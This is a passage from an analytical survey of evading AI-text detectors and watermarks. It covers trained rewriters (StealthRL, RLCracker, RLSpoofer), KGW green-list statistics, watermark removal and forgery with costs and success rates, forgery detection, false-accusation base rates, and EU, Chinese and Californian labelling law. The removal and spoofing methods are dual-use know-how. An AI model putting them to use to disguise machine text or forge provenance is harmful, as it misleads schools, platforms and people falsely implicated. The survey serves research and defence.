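One defense is to restrict fine-tuning. An attacker who can't train the best models has to use weaker ones, whose writing may be worse. But this decision belongs to model companies rather than detector makers, and a ban would also affect everyone who fine-tunes for ordinary reasons. It also couldn't stop people from fine-tuning models they have already downloaded. Nicks and colleagues consider this defense weak, since OpenAI already let customers fine-tune ChatGPT when they wrote their paper.

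A detector company could instead accept only trusted customers, such as teachers with an account through their school, so that attackers have no scores from it to train on. This would shut out some legitimate users, including students who want to check their own work before they submit it, and hurt companies that sell directly to the public. An attacker could still train against a free detector and hope that the resulting text also evades the restricted one, which worked well against Originality.

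The remaining option is to return only "AI" or "human" instead of a score. DPO then has to discard every pair in which both texts get the same label. How much this hurts depends on how good the detector is. If it flags 99% of a model's texts, and the labels within a pair are independent, only about 2% of pairs are usable:

$$2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0198.$$

Collecting 5,000 usable pairs would take about 500,000 queries instead of 10,000, raising the price from $150 to about $7,500. If the detector flags only 70% of the texts, 42% of pairs are usable and the price is about $360. GRPO has the same problem, since at a 99% detection rate all eight rewrites in a group would get the same label more than 92% of the time.

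Yes-or-no answers protect a strong detector much better than a weak one. The protection fades as the policy improves, because more of its texts pass and more pairs become usable. An attacker can avoid the early shortage of usable pairs by starting with pairs of human and machine text, which need no detector. Yes-or-no answers also prevent honest users from telling a borderline case from a clear one, which matters when a teacher has to decide whether to accuse someone.

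These drawbacks make Nicks and colleagues' pessimism reasonable, but their experiments cover only half of a round, because they trained generators against fixed detectors and never retrained a detector on the new text. Some detectors also held up when generators were trained directly against them, as Rivera Soto and colleagues' style detector did against DPO. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a fixed detector whose scores anyone can query is unsafe against a determined attacker.

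### Who pays for each round

Nicks and colleagues estimate that their attack costs a few hundred dollars in total and takes a few hours of training on consumer hardware. Retraining a detector doesn't take far more computing. Hu and colleagues trained RADAR on two GPUs, and Masrour and colleagues used eight for a 12-billion-parameter detector. Li and colleagues, though, list the computing needed to train the attacker and detector together as a limitation of GREATER.

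The defender's larger problem is getting the right training text, because it has to prepare for every attacker, whereas an attacker has to beat only the detector in use. A company can buy a month's access to a commercial humanizer and train its detector on the output, and the retrained detector then works against all of that tool's customers. It can't buy samples from a model that someone trained privately, so it has to build its own imitation of the attacker, as RADAR and GREATER do, and hope that a detector trained against the imitation also detects the private model's text.

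False accusations add a cost that an attacker doesn't have. Suppose a university receives 10,000 human essays and 1,000 humanized machine essays. At the default thresholds in the DAMAGE experiment, the results would be:

| Detector | Humanized essays caught | Honest students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without humanized training data | 731 | 27 |
| DAMAGE | 975 | 340 |

The retrained detector catches an additional 244 machine-written essays but also flags an additional 313 honest students. A university could raise the threshold to flag fewer honest students, but it would then miss some of the additional machine-written essays.

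Retraining doesn't always have this effect. After retraining, CodeGPTSensor+ flagged more edited human code in Java but much less in Python. Retraining can catch more evasive text without flagging more human writing if the evasive text still has traits that human writing lacks and the old detector had never learned them. If the evasive text overlaps with human writing, the total variation bound applies, and any further gain in detection has to come with more false positives.

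An institution that keeps submitted work can check it again with a later detector, and an attacker can't revise an essay after handing it in, so a text that passes today may not pass next year. But each check gives honest writers another chance of being flagged. If the errors were independent, five checks at a 1% false positive rate would flag 4.9% of honest texts at least once.

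## Removing and forging watermarks

A company that runs a language model can make it leave a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, in everything it writes. The company can then identify the model's text by looking only for that pattern, without judging the text's style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced KGW, the scheme that most later work attacks or extends.

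### The green-list test

Before generating each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to pick a random-looking fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, called the green list. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any non-green token by $e^{\delta}$, and then samples as usual.

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, the factor is 7.4. When all tokens are equally likely, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%. When the model is 99% sure of one token and that token isn't green, its probability stays at 93% or more. The watermark therefore does little harm where only one word fits, but those positions also carry almost no signal, and code is hard to watermark because it has so many of them.

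To check a text, anyone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count. They don't need the model. A text written without the key should contain about $\gamma T$ green tokens out of $T$. If it contains $g$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. For 200 tokens and $\gamma = 0.25$, chance predicts 50 green tokens with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 has a $z$ of about 6.5. If a rewrite lowers the count to 60, $z$ falls to about 1.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. In this example, that takes 75 green tokens.

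The rewrite still has 30% green tokens, slightly more than chance. If the share stays the same, $z$ grows with the square root of the length, so it would reach 4 at 1,200 tokens. The watermark is therefore harder to remove from longer texts. In an experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the test found the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token texts. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, such as in passages it had memorised.

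Unlike a detector that judges style, the green-list test needs no examples of human or machine writing. The key is unrelated to anyone's writing habits, so people who write in a second language are no more likely to be falsely flagged. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that people are far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce a watermark. Repetition can cause false alarms, because if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", each repetition of the name adds a green token. Detectors can avoid this by counting each repeated pair once.

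The key keeps marked text distinguishable from human text under the total variation bound, even if the model would otherwise write exactly like a person. But the test detects only text marked with that key, so a low $z$ can't distinguish between a human author, a different model and a successful rewrite.

### Training a model to remove the mark

A replacement token is green 25% of the time, compared with 45% of the tokens in the marked example. Each disturbed token lowers the green count by 0.2 on average, so lowering it from 90 to 74 means disturbing about 80 tokens. Each token also sets the green list for the next one, so a single replacement can disturb two tokens, and 40 well-spaced replacements, a fifth of the text, are enough. An ordinary paraphrase often changes more than that, though the watermark survived the DIPPER paraphraser in many of Krishna and colleagues' tests.

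Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, used DPO to train paraphrasers to remove watermarks. Their attacker knows how the watermark works but doesn't have the key, the provider's detector or any of the provider's watermarked text. The attacker applies the same kind of watermark to an open model using made-up keys, and can therefore detect the watermark in that model's text. In each preference pair, the preferred rewrite no longer has a detectable watermark and is still of good quality. Because the keys vary at random, the paraphraser learns to remove the watermark whatever the key is.

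Training these paraphrasers cost less than $10. On text from Llama-2-13B, with detection at a 1% false positive rate, they evaded the watermark they were trained against at least 96.6% of the time. Against watermarks not seen in training, the lowest evasion rate was 94.3%. All four watermarks in the main test encode their signal in the choice of individual tokens, which probably explains the transfer, since a rewrite that shares few short word sequences with the original evades them all.

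Much of this success doesn't depend on training. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated the watermarked text, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Llama removed one of the watermarks from 62% of texts and GPT-3.5 removed it from 86%, compared with 97% for a trained Qwen model. Training does remove more of the signal. For KGW text of about 500 tokens, the median p-value was 0.10 after an untrained model's paraphrase and 0.4 after a trained model's, while unwatermarked text would give about 0.5.

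Training the paraphraser seems to reduce quality only slightly. A language-model judge gave paraphrases of Llama-2-13B's text from the trained and untrained paraphrasers the same median grade, 0.92 out of 1, while perplexity rose from 4.7 to 6.7. But the judge received only the original prompt and the paraphrase, not the watermarked text, so a paraphrase that changed a detail could still get a perfect grade if it answered the prompt well.

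#### Removal without knowing the scheme

*RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has 100 watermarked answers and the questions that produced them, but neither the key nor the detector. It uses a variant of GRPO. Since no detector score is available, it rewards rewrites that keep the meaning and favour tokens that are likely under a reference model given only the question over tokens that are likely given the watermarked answer.

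A rewrite counted as a success if the detector did not flag it and its P-SP score, which measures similarity in meaning, was above 0.7. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text, SelfHash is a later version of KGW, and EWD gives more weight to tokens for which the model had several plausible options.

| Watermark and text length | Plain paraphrase | Reasoning first, no training | RLCracker |
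|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash, 500 tokens | 70% | 85% | 89% |
| SelfHash, 1,500 tokens | 36% | 78% | 82% |
| EWD, 500 tokens | 39% | 76% | 93% |
| EWD, 1,500 tokens | 10% | 41% | 64% |
| Unigram, 500 tokens | 39% | 40% | 74% |
| Unigram, 1,500 tokens | 5% | 5% | 64% |

An untrained model that reasoned before rewriting came within four points of RLCracker against SelfHash. Reasoning hardly helped against Unigram, where nearly all the improvement came from training. Unigram uses a fixed green list, so rearranging the neighbouring words has no effect and the rewriter has to replace the favoured words themselves. The 98.5% figure in the abstract is also for long Unigram texts, but it comes from a different model. The other three trained models scored 64–88% on the same test.

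On the shorter EWD texts, RLCracker's rewrites had an average P-SP score of 0.87, compared with 0.94 for plain paraphrases. Similarity scores of this kind can miss serious changes of meaning, so the seemingly small drop may understate the loss. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a worse result for RLCracker on watermarks that a model adds because its prompt tells it to. For one such watermark, 98% of RLCracker's rewrites succeeded under the loosest requirement for keeping the content, compared with 55% of plain paraphrases. Under the strictest requirement, 1% of RLCracker's rewrites succeeded, compared with 54% of plain paraphrases, so an attacker who needed to keep all the content would have done better without the training.

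Search can also replace training, as it did against ordinary detectors. *The Mark Fades*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, reports removal rates above 90% for several watermarks, using an evolutionary search that targets the tokens likely to carry the signal.

### Forging a watermark

Spoofing is the opposite failure, in which someone produces text that carries a model's watermark but that the model didn't write. A forger could make a company appear responsible for abuse or false medical advice. Some watermarks also encode a customer's identity, and forging one could incriminate that customer. Once forgeries are known to exist, whoever is really responsible for a marked text can also claim it was forged.

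Sadasivan and colleagues gave an early demonstration of watermark forging in 2023. They queried a small watermarked model and then wrote a passage by hand that passed the KGW test, according to *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), which also reports that the method doesn't carry over to chat models.

Jovanović and colleagues automated the attack and made it work on chat models. Their attacker knows the scheme but not the key, and can't query the detector. The attacker collects 30,000 marked responses, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and looks for tokens that follow certain words more often than they do in unmarked text. Those tokens are probably green. Another model can then favour them to forge the mark or avoid them to remove it.

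More than 80% of the texts forged to carry the SelfHash watermark, which researchers had considered safe, were of good quality and passed as watermarked on a detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate. The forgeries worked just as well when the text was harmful. One of the watermarked models refused every harmful request in the test, but the attacker's own, less restricted model could write the answers and add the stolen watermark.

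*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the RLCracker approach to forge watermarks instead of removing them. It trained a rewriter with GRPO on 100 pairs of human-like texts and their watermarked paraphrases, without knowledge of the watermarking scheme or access to the detector. A 4-billion-parameter model forged the PF watermark in 62% of cases while keeping P-SP above 0.7, compared with 6% for imitation training on 10,000 pairs.

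That result is sensitive to the number of pairs. In a further test with the same model and watermark, success was 61% with 100 pairs, but 21% with 50 and 25% with 200. RLSpoofer beat plain imitation by only one percentage point on KGW itself, 58% to 57%, though it needed a hundredth of the data.

DPO worked very well for removing watermarks but forged KGW in only about 1% of cases, probably because a forger has to match the pattern that one particular key produces, so practice on other keys doesn't help. To remove a watermark, a rewriter can move away from the marked text in almost any direction, and practice on made-up keys prepares it for the real one.

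### Telling forgeries from genuine marks

A high $z$ shows that a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, but not whether the watermarking program or a forger put them there. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, found that forged and genuine text differ in where the green tokens fall. A forger who learned from samples knows which tokens are green after a given word sequence only if that sequence appeared in the samples. Common sequences are more likely to appear there, so forged text has a higher share of green tokens after common sequences than after rare ones. The real program has the key, so it favors green tokens equally after both.

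Their test measures the correlation between how common each short sequence is and whether its last token is green. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because the model often has little choice of token in a common sequence. To allow for this, the provider has its model continue the opening words of the suspect text, then compares the correlation in the continuation with the correlation in the suspect text.

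The table shows the share of forgeries made with Jovanović and colleagues' method that the test caught while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine text as forged. Context is the number of previous tokens used to choose the green list.

| Length of suspect text | 1 token of context | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 62% | 16% | 47% |
| 1,000 tokens | 93% | 37% | 85% |
| 3,000 tokens | 100% | 91% | 100% |

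The test would often miss a single forged post but would catch a campaign of them from one account, because the provider can join several texts and test them as one. The test needs the key, so outsiders would have to trust the provider's claim that a damaging text is forged. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who adapts to the test could avoid leaving this trace. Their experiments predate RLSpoofer, whose rewriter learns from far fewer samples and may leave different traces.

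### Why removal and forgery pull against each other

A watermark that resists removal must survive changes to the text, including malicious ones. In piggyback spoofing, someone takes a genuine watermarked answer and inserts "not" or alters a dose, leaving the rest unchanged. In the example with 90 green tokens, replacing five words disturbs about ten tokens and lowers the green count by about two, so $z$ falls only from 6.5 to 6.2. The test would still attribute the altered advice to the model. This forger doesn't have to learn anything about the watermark, unlike the forgers Gloaguen and colleagues designed their test for. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, credits Pang and colleagues with identifying this conflict between resisting removal and preventing forgery.

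A watermark that survived faithful paraphrasing but broke whenever the meaning changed would avoid the conflict between resisting removal and resisting forgery. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) uses GRPO for defense, training the choice of green tokens jointly for detection, resistance to removal and resistance to forgery. It lists the partial conflict among these aims as a central difficulty.

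Using more context to set the green list also makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove. If three previous tokens set the list instead of one, a forger has vastly more lists to learn. But each replaced word then disturbs four tokens instead of two, so 20 well-spaced replacements would disturb as many tokens as 40 would with one token of context. Jovanović and colleagues found both effects. The ranges cover two watermarked models and two sets of prompts for each attack.

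| Watermark | Forged | Removed by DIPPER | Removed by DIPPER with the stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, 1 token of context | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| KGW, 3 tokens of context | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |
| SelfHash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |

SelfHash also uses three previous tokens, but only the candidate token and at most one of those three determine the colour, so many edits leave the colour unchanged. This made the watermark very hard to remove with DIPPER alone.

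Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the trade-off doesn't hold, because an attacker who has learned the rules of an easily forged scheme can also use them to remove the watermark. The last column of their table supports this for an attacker who spends $42 on queries. Designers still face a dilemma, though, because more context made forgery harder and removal easier, and a scheme whose rules have been stolen can be weak against both. The result also doesn't affect piggyback spoofing, because that attack depends on the watermark's robustness.

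### SynthID-Text

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is the watermark with the widest known use. It covers images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* calls the text version the first in production and says that no standard yet works across providers. Gloaguen and colleagues place the text version in the same broad family as KGW because it also uses a key and the preceding tokens to favour some words over others.

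In the RLCracker experiments, plain paraphrasing often removed SynthID-Text from 1,500-token texts, and stronger paraphrasers succeeded more often. The success rate was 39% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 54% with 4 billion, 78% with 8 billion, and 88% for GPT-4o. KGW was harder to remove, with success rates of 6% for the smallest model and 49% for GPT-4o. Diaa and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, on 256-token texts. No other method they tried had a better combination of evasion and quality than their trained paraphrasers, which had trained only on other watermarks.

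Both groups used the version in MarkLLM, an open toolkit, with keys and detection settings that may differ from those of Google's live service. The results show that the general design is vulnerable to paraphrasing, but they don't give the miss rate of Google's own detector.

### The limit set by unmarked models

Diaa and colleagues assume that the attacker's own model writes worse than the marked one, because otherwise the attacker would have no reason to use the marked one. This assumption also limits what any watermark can achieve. Let $q_m$ be the quality of the best marked model's text, $c$ the quality lost in removing the mark, and $q_u$ the quality of the best model that people can download and run without a watermark. Someone who wants unmarked text can get

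$$\max(q_u,\ q_m - c).$$

Even if removal ruined the text completely, people could still get text of quality $q_u$, so a watermark can reduce the quality available to them by at most $q_m - q_u$. If a downloadable model already writes a good enough school essay or hotel review, a perfect watermark on a better model doesn't prevent that use. The downloadable model's developer can't easily prevent it by adding a watermark to the sampling program, because people who run the model themselves can leave that step out.

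A weaker model can also be used to remove a watermark, because it only has to reword content that the stronger model has already supplied. The 7-billion-parameter paraphrasers preserved the judge's grade for text from a model ten times their size. Diaa and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that, under certain conditions, an attacker can remove any watermark by making enough small random changes to a text, as long as the attacker can tell whether its quality has held up.

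## What trained evasion means for provenance

### What a flag is worth

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a language model. The school's detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, or 9 of the other 900 essays. If it catches 45% of the machine essays, it flags 54 essays in total, and about 83% of the flags are right. If it catches only 2.4%, it flags about 11 essays, and about 21% of the flags are right. The 45% and 2.4% catch rates are roughly the averages that Ranganath and Ramesh measured before and after StealthRL rewrote the machine texts.

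In general, if a share $\pi$ of the essays is machine-written, the share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{machine}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

When cheating students use a trained rewriter, the detector still flags the same nine honest students but catches fewer of the cheaters. A disciplinary panel that has learned to trust flags will then start to be wrong most of the time. How far this has gone depends on how many of the cheating students use a trained rewriter, which the school can't observe.

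| Cheating students who use the rewriter | Machine essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| Half | 24 | 9 | 72% |
| Nine in ten | 7 | 9 | 43% |
| All | 2 | 9 | 21% |

If half of the students who submit machine-written essays use a model trained to evade detection, about 95% of the machine-written essays that the detector catches come from the other half. Students who take the extra trouble to use such a model are therefore less likely to face a hearing.

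The school also learns little when an essay isn't flagged. The chance that a model wrote it falls from 10% before the test to 5.8% in the first row and 9.9% in the last. A looser threshold makes matters worse. At a 5% false positive rate, the four detectors in the StealthRL tests caught an average of 7.6% of the rewrites, so the school would flag about 8 machine essays and 45 honest ones.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

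A detector with an average false positive rate of 1% can have a much higher rate for some writers. Suppose 90 of the 900 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their essays but only 0.56% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 1%, but the second-language writers receive about half of the false accusations despite being a tenth of the honest students.

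The best-known evidence for such a gap is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The TOEFL essays used a narrower vocabulary, which lowers perplexity.

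Newer detectors appear to do much better. In Masrour and colleagues' test, which included many second-language writers, GPTZero wrongly flagged under 2% of the human essays, and in Epoch AI's test it flagged no human text. But a detector company ran the first test, and the second used writing by established authors, so a school still has little independent evidence about students like its own.

Small false-positive rates also add up. At a 1% rate, a student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles a model's will keep that style, so the flags would fall repeatedly on fewer people.

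Ranganath and Ramesh argue that a flag takes up reviewers' time, can escalate, and can damage a writer's reputation, even if it only starts a human review, as people often argue.

### Evidence from outside the text

A detector analyzes only the finished text, and a model trained to evade detection can rewrite all of it. Records of how someone produced the text are harder to fake because rewriting the text doesn't change them.

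A provider's logs would be the most direct record of a text's origin, but nobody keeps any for a model that people run on their own computers. Schools and publishers can't count on commercial logs either, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes logging optional and requires companies that do it to let users control what the log holds and for how long.

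Drafts and edit history are easier to get. A word processor's version history shows sentences being added, moved and deleted, and an 800-word paste stands out. A student can retype machine text, or have a program type it with pauses, but inventing believable false starts takes more work. If a company sold a detector that scored edit histories, an attacker could train a model against that too. A missing history doesn't show that a machine wrote the text, since some people draft on paper.

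Signed metadata attaches a statement of origin to a file. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and uses a private key to sign both the hash and a statement such as "made with Claude". Anyone can check the signature, but forging it requires a trusted key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches this metadata to image files. It records that Claude was involved but doesn't identify the user.

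Removing signed metadata doesn't require training a model. Deleting it leaves an ordinary file, and copying text from a document into a web form leaves the metadata behind. Signed metadata therefore works well for people who want to prove where something came from, such as news photographers, but does little to expose an origin that someone wants to hide.

An oral examination shows whether the person who submitted a text understands it, which may be what the institution needed to know, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text.

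### What changes for each use

A trained rewriter does the most damage to detection in coursework, because the teacher often has a single short document and an accusation can end a degree. Other evidence is also easiest to get in coursework. A teacher can ask for drafts, compare an essay with the student's supervised writing, or spend ten minutes asking the student about it. Interviewing every student takes a lot of time. Interviewing only those flagged by a detector brings back the base-rate problem, though a falsely flagged student then faces a conversation instead of a penalty.

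In peer review, a specialised detector remained more useful. DEPO's rewrites often passed such a detector at its ordinary threshold, but the detector's scores still separated them almost completely from human reviews. Editors can also compare a review with the many others they hold by the same person. They can hide an instruction in the manuscript file that tells a model to add a recognisable pattern to its review. This catches people who upload the file without reading it, but a careful reviewer can delete the instruction, and a rewriter may remove the pattern. Editors can also ask a follow-up question about the paper, which a reviewer who has read it should be able to answer.

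Hiring tests may have a different base rate of machine-written answers. If half of 1,000 applicants submit machine-written answers and all of them use the rewriter, the detector flags 12 of these and 5 honest answers. About 71% of the flags are correct, but the detector misses 488 of the 500 machine-written answers. An applicant rejected over a false flag may never learn the reason and so be unable to contest it. Employers can avoid both problems by supervising the test, discussing the submitted answer with the applicant live, or allowing AI and grading what the applicant does with it.

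People who run influence operations can afford to train their own rewriter, and they can tolerate changes of meaning that would ruin an essay. Checking their posts one by one is close to hopeless. Platforms can instead average detector scores over an account's posts, though this may take dozens of posts if the rewriter imitates a style. They can also look for accounts that share devices, or that register or post at around the same time, because rewriting the text doesn't change those records.

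False positives matter least to developers who filter machine text out of training data. They can lose 5% of human documents with little harm, so they can set thresholds that flag more text and also discard text that scores as implausibly human, as StealthRL's rewrites did. This skews the collection by removing more of the writing of people whom detectors tend to misjudge. Few people write web pages to get past such a filter, but text disguised for other reasons, such as fake reviews, will get through. For older material, an archive copy from before chatbots became common is better evidence of human authorship than any detector score.

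Code often has no single author, since a developer and a model may both have worked on the same function. There is also less evidence on trained evasion for code than for prose. Version-control systems already record who submitted each change and when, and developers can sign their changes, but a signature shows who takes responsibility for a change, not who wrote it. An employer who worries about bugs or security holes has to test and review the code regardless of who wrote it. A programming teacher can ask the student to modify the program on the spot.

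### What the law requires

The EU, China and California all require companies to mark some AI-generated content. Their laws differ in whether they cover text and in how they deal with people who remove the marks.

| | Text covered? | Marking by the provider | Detection | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, except source code | Required | Provider must offer a way to check its marks | No ban on removal by users; a voluntary code restricts some companies |
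| China | Yes | Required | Platforms check for marks and other signs of AI | Banned, along with tools for it |
| California | No | Required | Provider must offer a free tool; large platforms get duties in 2027 | Provider must cancel the licence of a business that disables marking |

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who put AI systems on the market or into service under their own name, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make the content detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

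The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that marking without a means of detection doesn't satisfy the law. Marks must also be robust to "both common alterations and adversarial attacks", but only as far as is technically feasible, and a provider needn't use a method that isn't yet on the market. A company whose watermark fails against a trained paraphraser therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law.

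The guidelines require a mark on text whose "style, structure and meaning" have been changed beyond minor correction. A company that sells a humanizer in the EU would then have to mark its output as AI-generated, which defeats the product's purpose. This would apply even to a tool that preserves meaning, because the guidelines elsewhere exempt editing only if it does not materially affect meaning, style or intent, and humanizers are meant to change style.

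The law requires much less of individuals. Organisations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose that they used it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, these duties don't apply to students who use AI for homework, and Article 50 doesn't forbid users from removing a mark. Source code doesn't need a mark, and neither do comments that form an integral part of it.

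#### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission describes it as voluntary. Search Engine Journal reports about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the section for providers. OpenAI had earlier dropped plans for a text watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. Duties that also bind OpenAI's competitors reduce the risk that users would switch to them to avoid a watermark.

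For text inside a file such as a PDF, signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so signatories need only a watermark, which they must apply to anything longer than 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites drafting co-chair Kalina Bontcheva as saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the 200-token limit with major providers.

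The code lists paraphrasing, substitution of words or look-alike letters, and repeated translation as ordinary processing that a mark should survive where feasible. It also calls for signatories to test marks against deliberate removal and copying. Its rules on removal are narrower. Signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but this rule doesn't mention watermarks. They also must not market tools meant to circumvent machine-readable marks, but this binds only companies that sign the code, and humanizer companies have little reason to sign.

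Evasion training targets what the code calls forensic detection. The code makes this kind of detection optional because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's standards. Even for text watermarks, signatories may let only verified experts, including educational organisations, use the detectors, because results can mislead. This restriction also happens to keep most attackers from getting the scores they would need for training.

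#### What a mark proves

A watermark can also lead to false accusations even when the mark is real, because the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies using Claude to tidy or translate a press release could put an AI signature on text that people drafted. Anthropic answers that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to register. Translations do carry the mark because Claude chooses every word, although the EU guidelines don't require it.

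Anthropic also says that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A school that treated every watermarked essay as cheating would punish students who wrote in their own language and had Claude translate, which some courses may allow. It would also miss students who afterwards ran the essay through a model that doesn't watermark its output.

#### China and California

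China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If there is none, they must look for other traces of AI and, if they find any, label the content as suspected AI output. No one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

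Even this ban covers only part of the problem. If text never had a label, as with text from a privately run model, a rewriter trained to lower a detector's score has no label to remove. The platform then has to rely on the kind of detection that the rewriter was trained to defeat.

California's law doesn't apply to text, so it doesn't cover a disguised essay or program. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the law has covered images, video and audio from services with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible one, and supply a detection tool, which the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires to be free. Starting in January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosures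 must revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026).

### Whether to rely on detectors

Nicks and colleagues advise against relying on AI-text detectors, and some institutions have reached the same view. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It reasoned that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

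Turnitin rightly tells schools not to treat a score as the sole basis for action against a student. How much a score adds to other evidence depends on whether students evade the detector. Suppose a teacher also finds an invented citation, and that such citations are 20 times as common in machine essays as in human ones. If a tenth of essays are machine-written, the citation alone makes it 69% likely that a model wrote this one. A flag from the detector that catches 45% raises this to 99%, if the two clues are independent. If every cheating student uses the rewriter, the flag raises it only to 84%. Most of the evidence then comes from the citation, which the teacher could have found without the detector.

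David and Gervais defend evasion itself, arguing that detectors threaten authors' privacy and freedom because a school or publisher may penalise someone who legitimately used AI for help. Their training data fits this case better than most, since it consists of human-written abstracts reworded by a model, so the ideas came from people. The argument is persuasive for a blogger whose readers have no particular right to know how the text was produced, but much weaker for a student taking an exam, who has agreed to rules about help. A rewriter also offers little to someone falsely accused of using AI, because it turns their own essay into machine-worded text, which some detectors may flag more easily.

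#### Publishing the attack

Ranganath and Ramesh released the code and trained model for StealthRL to encourage tougher tests of detectors. The release helped Wang, Shen and colleagues check the results. They reran StealthRL and found that it was weak against RADAR, a detector missing from the original tests. Detector companies can also train their detectors on a public model's output.

The case against releasing a model trained to evade detectors is that it saves an attacker nearly all of the work, since someone who downloads it needs neither detector scores nor any knowledge of reinforcement learning. Students and small-time spammers probably gain the most, because a well-funded influence operation could have trained its own model.

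EU law leaves this choice largely to researchers. The AI Act excludes systems and models built solely for scientific research, and under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 doesn't apply to open-source models that aren't complete AI systems. Someone who turns a released model into a public service would become a provider and have to mark the service's output.

Researchers could keep most of the benefit of publishing without making their model weights public. They could release the rewritten texts, which are mainly what detector builders need, and share the weights privately with people who want to test them. This wouldn't stop a skilled attacker, who could repeat the training from the published method, but it would keep a finished tool away from people who can't do that training themselves. Publishing a detector can also help people train evasion models. OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector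 in 2019, and Ranganath and Ramesh later used it to train StealthRL.
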